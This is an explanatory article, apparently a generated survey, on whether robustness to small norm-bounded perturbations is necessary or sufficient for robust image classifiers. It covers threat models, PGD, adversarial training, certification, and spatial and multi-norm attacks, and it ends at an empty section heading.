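# Is robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary or sufficient for a robust classifier?

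## Norm balls, adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers in adversarial robustness study how such programs behave when someone chooses the picture to make them fail. Since 2013 most of them have worked on a narrow form of the problem, in which the attacker starts with an ordinary picture and may change it only slightly, with the size of the change measured by a mathematical norm. They disagree about whether a classifier must withstand these small changes to count as robust, and about whether withstanding them is enough.

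### The 2013 finding

Neural networks, which now do most image classification, take a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image h pixels high and w pixels wide has 3hw numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs used for many results in this field, has ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 3,072 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The network computes a probability for each class and returns the class with the highest. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

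Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from the plausible premise that a small change to an image cannot change what kind of object it shows. A network that recognises objects well should therefore keep its answer under small changes. To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the shortest change r, in Euclidean length, that would make the network assign that label to x + r. Finding the shortest change exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimisation method. It found a change that produced the wrong label for every image on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one illustration, AlexNet, an image classifier of the period, labels a column of unrelated altered pictures "ostrich".

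Random noise does far less damage than the changes found by the search. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable, whereas changes of about 0.06 found by the search reduced it to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks, so the errors were evidently not just an accident of one training run, although in the MNIST tests the share ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

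### Two definitions

Szegedy and colleagues called their altered pictures adversarial examples, meaning slightly changed versions of inputs that the model handled correctly. Researchers still use the term that way, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Goodfellow, the co-author who coined the term, has since adopted a broader definition. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it began as a clean image. A phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag qualifies because Goodfellow looked for an odd setting that would confuse the classifier. An input counts even if it fails to fool the model; otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

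Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also adopt the broad definition, and note that much of the recent literature states or implies the narrow one. A classifier that withstands every small change has no adversarial examples under the narrow definition, but may still have some under the broad one, because small changes are only one source of them.

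### Threat models, norms and the ball

The broad definition doesn't limit what the attacker can do, and nobody can test a defence against every possible attack. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be to cause any error, or a particular one, such as classifying a malicious program as harmless. The usual assumption is that the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters (a "white-box" attack), because defenders can't count on keeping a design secret. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

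Norms enter with the attacker's capabilities. Write δ for the change, a list of numbers δ₁ to δₙ that the attacker adds to the n values of the image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the three measures of its size in wide use:

- L0 is the number of entries of δ that are not zero. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than single colour values.
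- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). It can stay small when many values change a little.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value, max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|), regardless of how many values change.

The attacker may add any δ whose norm is at most ε, the budget. The norm ball around x is the set of inputs the attacker can reach, all x + δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Under L∞, the "ball" is a box that extends ε to either side of every value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard with fixed budgets, which for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2.

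It is tempting to read 0.5 as the larger allowance, since 8/255 is only about 0.031. But suppose the attacker moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, as the L∞ budget permits. The L2 length of that change is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74,

about three and a half times the L2 budget. Suppose instead that the attacker spends an L2 budget of 0.5 on a single value. That value moves across half of its whole range, nearly sixteen times as far as the L∞ budget permits. Both changes are possible on any image, because a value between 0 and 1 always has room to move by 0.5 in at least one direction. So neither ball contains the other, although they overlap.

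| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L∞ size | L2 size | In the L∞ ball (8/255)? | In the L2 ball (0.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | yes | no |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| 254 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | just under 0.5 | yes | yes |
| All 3,072 values by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | yes | yes |

### Robust accuracy and how researchers estimate it

A classifier f has norm robustness at an image x if it gives the correct label y everywhere in the ball around x. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds:

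robust accuracy = share of test pairs (x, y) with f(x + δ) = y for every δ such that ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The unchanged image lies in the ball as well, so a picture that the classifier gets wrong to begin with counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed "clean" accuracy, the score on unaltered pictures. Training needs a quantity that responds to small adjustments of the parameters, and for this researchers use the worst-case loss,

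ρ(θ) = E₍x,y₎ ( max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. Without the maximum, this is the ordinary training objective.

Because of the maximum, computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for these balls even with a single-layer network, as Croce and colleagues note, and exact methods do not scale to large networks. Published figures are therefore bounds. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example, and proofs give a lower bound.

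The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. For an L∞ ball, the attack starts at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each value of the image. It then moves every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any value more than ε from the original to that limit (the projection), and repeats the cycle. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 with an ε of 8/255, and took twenty steps in the hardest test. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. That suggests the search seldom misses a point with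 much higher loss, though such points could still exist.

An earlier method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes a single step of full size ε. The paper also explains why even one step works. If a model responds roughly linearly to its input, through n weights of average magnitude m, then changing each input value by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. The L∞ size of the change is ε however many input values there are, but its effect on the output grows with their number.

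Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images. For each batch, projected gradient descent finds a high-loss version of every image, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on these altered images, which keep their original labels. The search starts again each time an image comes up, because the network has changed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as a regular one. Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the twenty-step attack.

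The RobustBench leaderboard shows roughly how much robust accuracy has improved since. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, it reduces an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.78% to 0.0%. The model from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, and the leading model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the latter in first place. These scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower them. Another model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack better suited to its design reduced that to 73.10%.

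*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models average 53.44% robust accuracy under the L∞ budget and 76.36% under the L2 budget, and it calls the L2 budget the weaker threat. The sizes worked out above show that the L2 ball includes changes that the L∞ ball excludes, so "weaker" can only mean easier to withstand in practice.

A certificate replaces the search with a proof. It establishes that no change within a stated radius of a given input alters the prediction, against attacks known or unknown. (It does not establish that the prediction is right, so a certified robust accuracy counts only the images that the classifier also labels correctly.) Randomized smoothing is a widely used way to obtain one. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the majority label wins. A small change to the image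 barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only so far. If the top class wins a share p_A of the vote and the runner-up p_B, the theorem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a safe L2 radius of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64, which covers the standard L2 budget. To cover the L∞ budget as well, R would have to reach 1.74, and with the same noise that takes a vote of about 99.97%. In practice the shares are estimates from a finite sample, so the guarantee is statistical.

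Goodfellow points out that each certificate available in 2018 held only for one particular norm ball. Within that ball, though, a proof can leave little uncertainty about robust accuracy. One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

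### Why researchers chose a ball

Robust accuracy requires a correct label for every image in the ball, and nobody has looked at more than a few of them. With whole-number pixel values, the L∞ ball of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, so the number of images in it can have about 3,780 digits. Human labelling is slow and expensive even for the few images that an attack produces. Evaluations avoid this by extending a known label to its neighbourhood. If the original is a horse, everything within ε of it counts as a horse. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training in the same way, with the human replaced by a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Because no human has to label the new images, a computer can run the whole evaluation.

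This also explains how large the budget ε should be. Goodfellow argues that it should be as large as possible without changing the input's true class, because the aim is to test as much of the input space as possible. Many readers assume that ε is small so that the change will be invisible, which he calls a misconception. The early argument for L∞ was that a classifier should not react to differences too small for the data to record, which in an 8-bit image file means differences below 1/255. That argument does not justify a budget of 8/255, which depends on the further judgement that altering pixels by eight such steps does not change what object the picture shows.

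Goodfellow prefers L∞ to L2 on the same grounds and illustrates this with handwritten digits. One image of a 4 and one of a 9 are only 2.83 apart in L2, while uniform random noise that leaves a 4 clearly legible measures 4.8, so an L2 ball wide enough to include the noise may well include a different digit. In L∞, the noise measures 0.3, and the closest pair of different digits (excluding 1s) is 0.76 apart. Carlini and Wagner declined to say which norm is best and warned that none matches human perception perfectly. Every version of the test relies on the assumption, stated by Carlini and colleagues, that small changes under the chosen measure do not change the true class.

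Goodfellow called the norm-ball game a toy, and neither side thinks it fully describes what attackers do. Croce and colleagues call norm robustness "necessary but not sufficient". Carlini and colleagues hold that a model without it will "almost certainly" lack robustness under more realistic threat models too. Mądry and Kolter, in their 2018 tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, set aside the question of which changes to allow but insisted that small norm-bounded ones had to be addressed. Gilmer and colleagues reply that most defence papers have studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. The two sides disagree about whether norm robustness is necessary and whether the field was right to start with it.

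## What it means for norm robustness to be necessary or sufficient

Let x be an input with true label y. The norm ball B contains every changed version of x within the allowed norm distance. The set S contains the changed versions that a classifier must label y to count as robust. Every member of S must have y as its true label, since otherwise y would be the wrong answer. The largest possible S is the label-preserving set, which contains all changed versions that careful humans would still label y. An application may call for a smaller S because its attackers can produce only some of those versions.

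A classifier is robust on a set if it gives the label y to every point in the set. Norm robustness is necessary if every classifier that is robust on S is also robust on B, and sufficient if every classifier that is robust on B is also robust on S.

### Which set lies inside the other

Norm robustness is necessary if and only if B lies inside S. If B lies inside S, a classifier that is right on all of S is also right on all of B. Otherwise, B contains some point z outside S, and a classifier that answers y everywhere except at z is robust on S but not on B. By the same argument with B and S swapped, norm robustness is sufficient if and only if S lies inside B.

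| How B and S lie | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| B inside S, and S larger | yes | no |
| S inside B, and B larger | no | yes |
| B and S identical | yes | yes |
| Each has points that the other lacks | no | no |

B can extend beyond S for two reasons. The more serious is that some point of B may have a different true label, in which case a classifier must misclassify that point to pass the norm test. The other is that the attackers in question may be unable to produce every point of B, even though all of them have the label y. Passing the test then requires more robustness than the application needs, but it does not require an error.

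### An upper limit on robust accuracy

Robust accuracy comes in degrees, and inclusion has a consequence for these too. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define an error rate for any set of allowed changes, whether or not it is a norm ball. An input counts as an error if at least one change in the set makes the classifier wrong, so a larger set can only add errors. If B lies inside S for every test input, it follows that

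robust accuracy on S ≤ robust accuracy on B.

The leading CIFAR-10 model, which scores 73.71% in the L∞ ball, can therefore score no higher on any S that contains that ball, but we can't infer how much lower it might score. A certificate doesn't help, because a minimum proven for B isn't guaranteed for a larger S.

The fall can be total, as an artificial task that Tramèr and Boneh analyse makes clear. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input value, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise, and each of many further values is only weakly related to y. Consider a classifier that returns the sign of x₀, with p₀ = 0.95. An L∞ attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change that sign, so robust accuracy in the L∞ ball is 95%. An L1 attacker, whose budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, can spend a budget of 2 on x₀ alone and reverse it, which brings robust accuracy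 down to zero. If S includes both kinds of change, the classifier scores 95% on B and 0% on S. A cleverer classifier would not rescue the situation. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for suitable budgets, every classifier has an error rate of at least one half when averaged over the two attackers, so none can exceed 50% on the combined set. (That labels survive both kinds of change is a stipulation of the task.)

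### A perfect classifier that fails the norm test

Suppose each input is a single number whose true label is positive above 0 and negative otherwise. The input is 0.2 and the budget is 0.3, so the ball runs from −0.1 to 0.5. The perfect classifier correctly labels −0.05 negative, so it fails the norm test at 0.2. A classifier that passes the test must label the whole ball positive, so it mislabels every point in the ball below 0. It may also mislabel points outside the ball, such as 0.6. At this budget, norm robustness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient.

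With a budget of 0.1, the ball around 0.2 runs from 0.1 to 0.3 and contains only positive points, so norm robustness at 0.2 is now necessary. It is still not sufficient, because a classifier can be norm robust at 0.2 and mislabel 0.05, which is outside the ball.

The same problem lowers a perfect classifier's score over a whole dataset. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the budget is 0.3, the perfect classifier fails at every input within 0.3 of the label boundary at zero, so its robust accuracy is 70%. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which the input is a string of bits and the label depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. Flipping any one of those bits reverses the true label, so with a budget of one bit, the perfect classifier's robust accuracy is zero.

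Gourdeau and colleagues attribute the problem to a choice between two definitions. "Constant in the ball" robustness requires a classifier to give every point in the ball the true label of the original input. "Exact in the ball" robustness requires it to give each point that point's own true label. At 0.2 on the number line, the perfect classifier meets only the exact definition, while a classifier that always answers "positive" meets only the constant one. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact definition, as do Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. But the constant definition is the most widely used, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), and it doesn't require researchers to label every point in the ball.

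The two definitions agree if every input close to x has the same true label as x, an assumption that Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity". This is again the inclusion of B in S, where S is the label-preserving set.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) show what happens to training when the assumption fails. Their version of it, the margin condition, holds if, with probability 1, the Bayes optimal rule (the rule with the lowest error rate the data allow) keeps its answer everywhere within the budget of an input. In that case, a training objective that combines ordinary error with a penalty for norm failures still has a Bayes optimal classifier as its solution. If no Bayes optimal rule meets the condition, a heavy enough penalty makes the solution less accurate than the optimum. In a simulation, they drew inputs from two squares with a gap between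 them and made the labels noisy enough that no classifier could have an error rate below 30%. Training with L∞ budgets up to the margin of 1 reached that 30%, but with larger budgets and a heavy penalty, the error rate rose above it.

One remedy, from Suggala and colleagues, is to count a change as adversarial only if it lies in the ball B and preserves the true label. Robustness to these changes is necessary by construction, because they are all label-preserving, but it is still not sufficient. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) instead adjusts the radius, requiring a constant label around x only as far as an optimal classifier's own label is constant. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) gives another reason to vary the radius. A large fixed radius lowers accuracy, because no classifier can robustly give different labels to two points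 whose balls intersect, while a small one gives up robustness at points far from any other class. Both remedies, however, need a reference that supplies true labels away from the data.

For B and S to coincide, the measure of distance must place every input with the same label as x closer to x than any input with a different label (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*). Ordinary distance fails this condition even on the number line, where the input 0.2 is 1.8 away from 2.0, which is also positive, but only 0.25 away from −0.05, which is negative. Under such a distance, no budget rules out both kinds of error. If the ball stops short of the nearest input of another class, a classifier can pass the test and still make sensitivity errors outside the ball, changing its answer although the true label has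 not changed. If the ball reaches further, passing the test forces an invariance error, in which the classifier keeps its answer although the true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a suitable distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because with such a distance one could label any input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

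### From claims about perception to claims about classifiers

Much of the argument about norms concerns how images look to people. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) conclude, partly from user studies, that nearness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. The words "necessary" and "sufficient" swap when the argument moves from images to classifiers, so if nearness is not necessary for images to look alike, norm robustness is not sufficient for a robust classifier.

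If nearness is not necessary for similarity, some images far from x still look like x. They belong to the label-preserving set S but not to B, so norm robustness is not *sufficient*. If nearness is not sufficient for similarity, some images in B do not look like x. If they also have a different true label from x, they fall outside S, and norm robustness is not *necessary* at that budget.

The proviso about labels matters because a green-tinted photograph of a cat looks different from the original but still shows a cat. The budget matters too, because a smaller ball may contain no image of another class. Norm robustness is then necessary again, but the smaller ball is less likely to cover S. Both problems can occur at once. In the handwritten digits that Goodfellow used to argue against the L2 norm, a ball of radius 3 around the 4 contains the 9 but excludes the noisy 4, which is still legible.

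### Conditions relative to an oracle

Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, which they first posted in 2016, looked for conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for robustness. They measure closeness by the standards of an oracle, a noise-free source of true labels such as a human annotator. Both the classifier f₁ and the oracle f₂ work in two steps: they extract features from the input and then apply a simple rule to those features. Each therefore has its own distance between inputs, d₁ for the classifier and d₂ for the oracle. A classifier is "strong-robust" if it almost always gives the same answer to two inputs that the oracle labels alike and finds close:

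P( f₁(x) = f₁(x′) | f₂(x) = f₂(x′), d₂(x, x′) < δ₂ ) > 1 − η,

where δ₂ and η are small positive constants.

Their main theorem applies to classifiers that are "continuous almost everywhere". Such a classifier is strong-robust if and only if

d₂(x, x′) < δ₂ implies d₁(x, x′) < δ₁,

that is, if inputs close for the oracle are also close for the classifier. (In topological language, the classifier's distance generates a finer topology than the oracle's.) A second theorem says that it is enough for the implication to run in both directions. For classifiers that are not continuous almost everywhere, Wang and colleagues prove only sufficient conditions. These add a limit of η on the probability that the classifier separates two inputs that are close under both distances and that the oracle labels alike.

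The "if" half of the main theorem is sound, but its continuity assumption is stronger than the name suggests. Wang and colleagues define it as zero probability that two inputs closer than δ₁ in the classifier's features receive different labels. A threshold on the number line violates this, however small δ₁ is, if inputs occur arbitrarily close to the threshold on both sides, because there is then a positive probability of drawing two inputs within δ₁ of each other on opposite sides. The assumption is in effect a margin condition like the one in Suggala and colleagues' theorems, but stated in the classifier's features.

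The "only if" half needs a further assumption, that a classifier gives different labels to inputs that are far apart in its features. The proof relies on this, but a classifier may extract a feature and then ignore it. For example, Wang and colleagues count a classifier that always returns the same label as strong-robust, and it can extract any features. This gap also weakens their best-known corollary, that a single feature the oracle does not use is enough to ruin strong-robustness. The corollary is plausible for a classifier that relies on the extra feature, since an attacker can then change that feature without the oracle detecting any difference, but a classifier that extracts the feature and ignores it can still be strong-robust.

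Another corollary is that a classifier is strong-robust if it shares the oracle's feature space and both measure distance by norms, even different ones, but only for a small enough δ₂. A change that is small in L∞ can be large in L2, as the CIFAR-10 budgets showed, so a fixed budget in one norm can far exceed a fixed margin in the other. The corollary does not settle which norm to use, because the dispute over norm robustness is about fixed budgets. The pixel norm appears in the theorems only as a stand-in for the oracle's distance. Wang and colleagues found this substitution in most earlier work.

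### Four claims that share the word "necessary"

Inclusion determines whether norm robustness is *logically* necessary, which is a claim about every possible classifier. The perfect classifier on the number line is a counterexample, so the claim is false. But researchers who call norm robustness necessary often mean something different.

One reading of "necessary" is *empirical*, meaning that the classifiers people can actually build do not withstand realistic attacks unless they also withstand small norm-bounded ones. Carlini and colleagues make a claim of this kind, which they qualify with "almost certainly." A trained network that withstood realistic attacks but failed the norm test would be evidence against the claim, but a classifier invented for a proof is not. The claim also doesn't require the norm ball B to lie inside the label-preserving set S. If an attack within B produces an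 image that plainly still shows the original object, that image is also in S, so the classifier has failed on S too.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) apply this kind of necessity to a different property in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 by one measure, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class. Across 18 networks, those with a lower dimension had higher robust accuracy, and Salvatore and colleagues call a low dimension a likely "prerequisite" for robustness. Their evidence is this correlation and a geometric argument in a simplified model. A network with high robust accuracy and a high dimension would count against the claim.

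Norm robustness might also be necessary for *security*, meaning that attackers will succeed against any system that lacks it. Here S contains only what attackers can produce and would have reason to use, and it may have little to do with a norm. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where the attacker must keep the program's malicious behaviour but need not keep the change small. Even where B lies inside the label-preserving set, norm robustness may be unnecessary for security if attackers cannot make small, precise changes to the input or do not need to.

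Finally, solving the norm-bounded problem might be a necessary step in *research*, meaning that it has to come first. This does not follow from logical necessity. If B lay inside S, a method that made classifiers robust on all of S would also make them robust on B, and nobody would have had to solve the smaller problem first. The norm-bounded problem could also be a good place to start even at a budget where the perfect classifier fails the test, provided that the methods carry over. Carlini and colleagues call work on it "a useful exercise", which is a weaker claim than that research must begin there.

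## Robustness inside the ball and failures outside it

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images the shift is a large change in any norm. For example, if the left half of a CIFAR-10-sized image is black and the right half is white, moving it one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 pixels from white to black, so 96 colour values change by 1. The L∞ size of this change is 1, nearly 32 times the standard budget of 8/255. Its L2 size is √96 ≈ 9.8, nearly 20 times the budget of 0.5.

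The shifted picture belongs to the label-preserving set but lies outside both balls, so robustness inside the balls does not logically guarantee a robust classifier. Hardly anyone claims that it does, but it is worth testing the weaker, empirical claim that networks which learn to withstand small norm-bounded changes will in practice withstand other harmless changes too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had hoped that solutions to the norm-bounded problem would generalise in this way, according to a paper by Gilmer and colleagues that Goodfellow co-wrote.

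### Large changes that preserve the label

Gilmer and colleagues tried two attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which no previous attack had broken within its L∞ budget of 0.3. The first attack changes only the background, meaning every pixel more than two steps away from any pixel brighter than 0.7, and it reduced the network's robust accuracy to 0%. The second draws a line across the image at a random angle and repeats this until the network makes a mistake. It requires no knowledge of the network's design, parameters or training data, and it took a median of six tries.

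The digit remains readable in both cases. A larger budget would not solve the problem, because a ball wide enough to include the altered images would also include images of other digits.

Cameras produce rotated and slightly shifted images all the time, so these are harder to dismiss as unlike the training data than a digit surrounded by clutter. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed an attacker to rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its width and height, which is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker has so few quantities to choose that it can try a grid of 775 combinations and keep any that the network misclassifies.

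| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.31% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 98.65% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 80.21% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, adversarial training made the network much more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10 it helped a little against the two combined, but the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one against shifts alone (59% versus 66%) and rotations alone (21% versus 25%), perhaps because its clean accuracy was lower. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to L∞ noise and robustness to rotations and shifts are largely independent. When they added L∞ noise to rotated and shifted images, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate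 losses.

The transformed images are not too difficult to classify. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, and at test time took a majority vote over several transformed copies. This raised accuracy under the grid attack to 98% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. The failures were also not due to parts of the picture falling off the edge. On CIFAR-10 images with a black border wide enough to prevent this, an ordinary network still scored only 6.55%.

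The standard attack does not carry over to rotations either. Gradient-based search works well inside norm balls, but it left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.69% accuracy, whereas grid search reduced accuracy to 2.80%. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a search that only moves toward higher loss gets stuck. Someone who tested for rotations with gradient-based search would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

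### Why robustness to one norm may not carry over to another

The failures so far involve changes that no norm describes well, but a classifier that is robust to small changes in one norm can also fail against small changes in another. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in the artificial task introduced earlier, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over an L∞ attack and an L1 attack.

As before, the label y is +1 or −1, and x₀ equals it 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weakly related values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.02y and standard deviation 1. Each value alone is almost useless for predicting y, but their sum has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches y about 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore do well using either x₀ or the sum.

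Each source of evidence is vulnerable to a different attacker. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can move each of the 10,000 values by 0.04 towards the other class, which gives them exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label, but it can barely alter x₀. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse x₀ but cannot shift all the other values this way, because that would require a budget of 10,000 × 0.04 = 400.

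After the L∞ attack, an input with the label +1 has x₀ distributed as for +1 and its other values as for −1. An input with the label −1 has the same distribution after the L1 attack, which makes x₀ distributed as for +1 and leaves the other values alone. The classifier therefore cannot tell the two inputs apart. If it answers +1 with probability p, it is right with probability p on the first input and 1 − p on the second. The same reasoning applies with the labels exchanged, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to exactly 100% and average 50%. Any better attack within the same budgets would only lower these accuracies.

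Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar theorem for L∞ noise and rotations. The spatial attacker hides x₀ by moving it to one of N positions among the weak values (49 positions for shifts of up to three pixels). The average error rate is then at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

The implications for photographs are less clear. In the artificial task, the same attacked input can come from either label, so even a perfect observer would fail. A person can still recognise most photographs after either kind of attack, so enough evidence survives for a classifier to withstand both. The theorem is better read as a model of classifiers that rely on weak statistical cues, as Tramèr and Boneh suspect current networks do.

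Their experiments show where the conflict arises in practice. On MNIST, they trained each network against attacks in one norm, with budgets of 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2, and tested it against attacks in all three. They also trained one network on the strongest of the three attacks for each image. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

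| Attacks used in training | L∞ | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Strongest of the three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Training against L∞ attacks gave almost no protection against attacks in the other norms, although training against L1 attacks protected fairly well against L2 attacks, and vice versa. Tramèr and Boneh traced the L∞ result to the network's first layer, which had learned to filter out pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black (0), so an L∞ attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot raise them above that threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can, by making larger changes to fewer pixels. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network has the same kind of threshold, which probably helps explain why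 the background attack worked so well.

The threshold also makes gradient-based attacks unreliable in those other norms. Small changes to a pixel below the threshold have almost no effect on the output, so the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. The L∞-trained network appeared to have 78.1% accuracy under projected gradient descent in L2, but an attack that does not use gradients reduced this to 14.0%. Because of this problem, known as gradient masking, a careless test could make robustness seem to carry over to other norms when it does not.

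The failures are less severe on CIFAR-10. A network trained only on L1 attacks, with a budget of about 7.8, scored 53.4% under L∞ attacks of 4/255, where an ordinary network scored 0.0%. A network trained on L∞ attacks scored 71.0% under L∞ attacks but only 16.4% under L1 attacks. So some robustness carries over between norms, but the amount depends on the dataset and on the norm used in training.

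Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give a geometric reason why robustness in L∞ may not carry over to L2. Suppose one class lies on a sphere and the other on a larger sphere with the same centre. The boundary that stays as far as possible from both classes in L2 is a third sphere halfway between them. The boundary equally far from both in L∞ has a different shape. Moving every coordinate slightly covers a small distance in L∞ but a large one in L2, so in high dimensions most of this boundary lies close to the inner sphere. With radii of 1 and 2 in 3,072 dimensions, by their formula, part of the L∞ boundary is within about 0.03 of the inner sphere in L2, whereas the halfway sphere is 0.5 away.

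Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to reject the charge that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had "overfitted" to L∞. They argue, rightly it seems, that the network did what it was trained to do and that nobody should have expected L2 robustness as well. They also conclude that no single boundary can in general be optimally robust in every norm, but their example does not establish this. The two spheres come within 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018 of each other in L∞, so no boundary can guarantee an L∞ margin of more than half that, 0.009. The halfway sphere guarantees exactly this margin, because any change that crosses it has an L2 size of at least 0.5 and hence an L∞ size of at least 0.5/√3,072. It therefore has the largest possible worst-case margin in both norms. The example does explain why training for L∞ alone may produce a boundary that is fragile in L2.

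### Training on several norms

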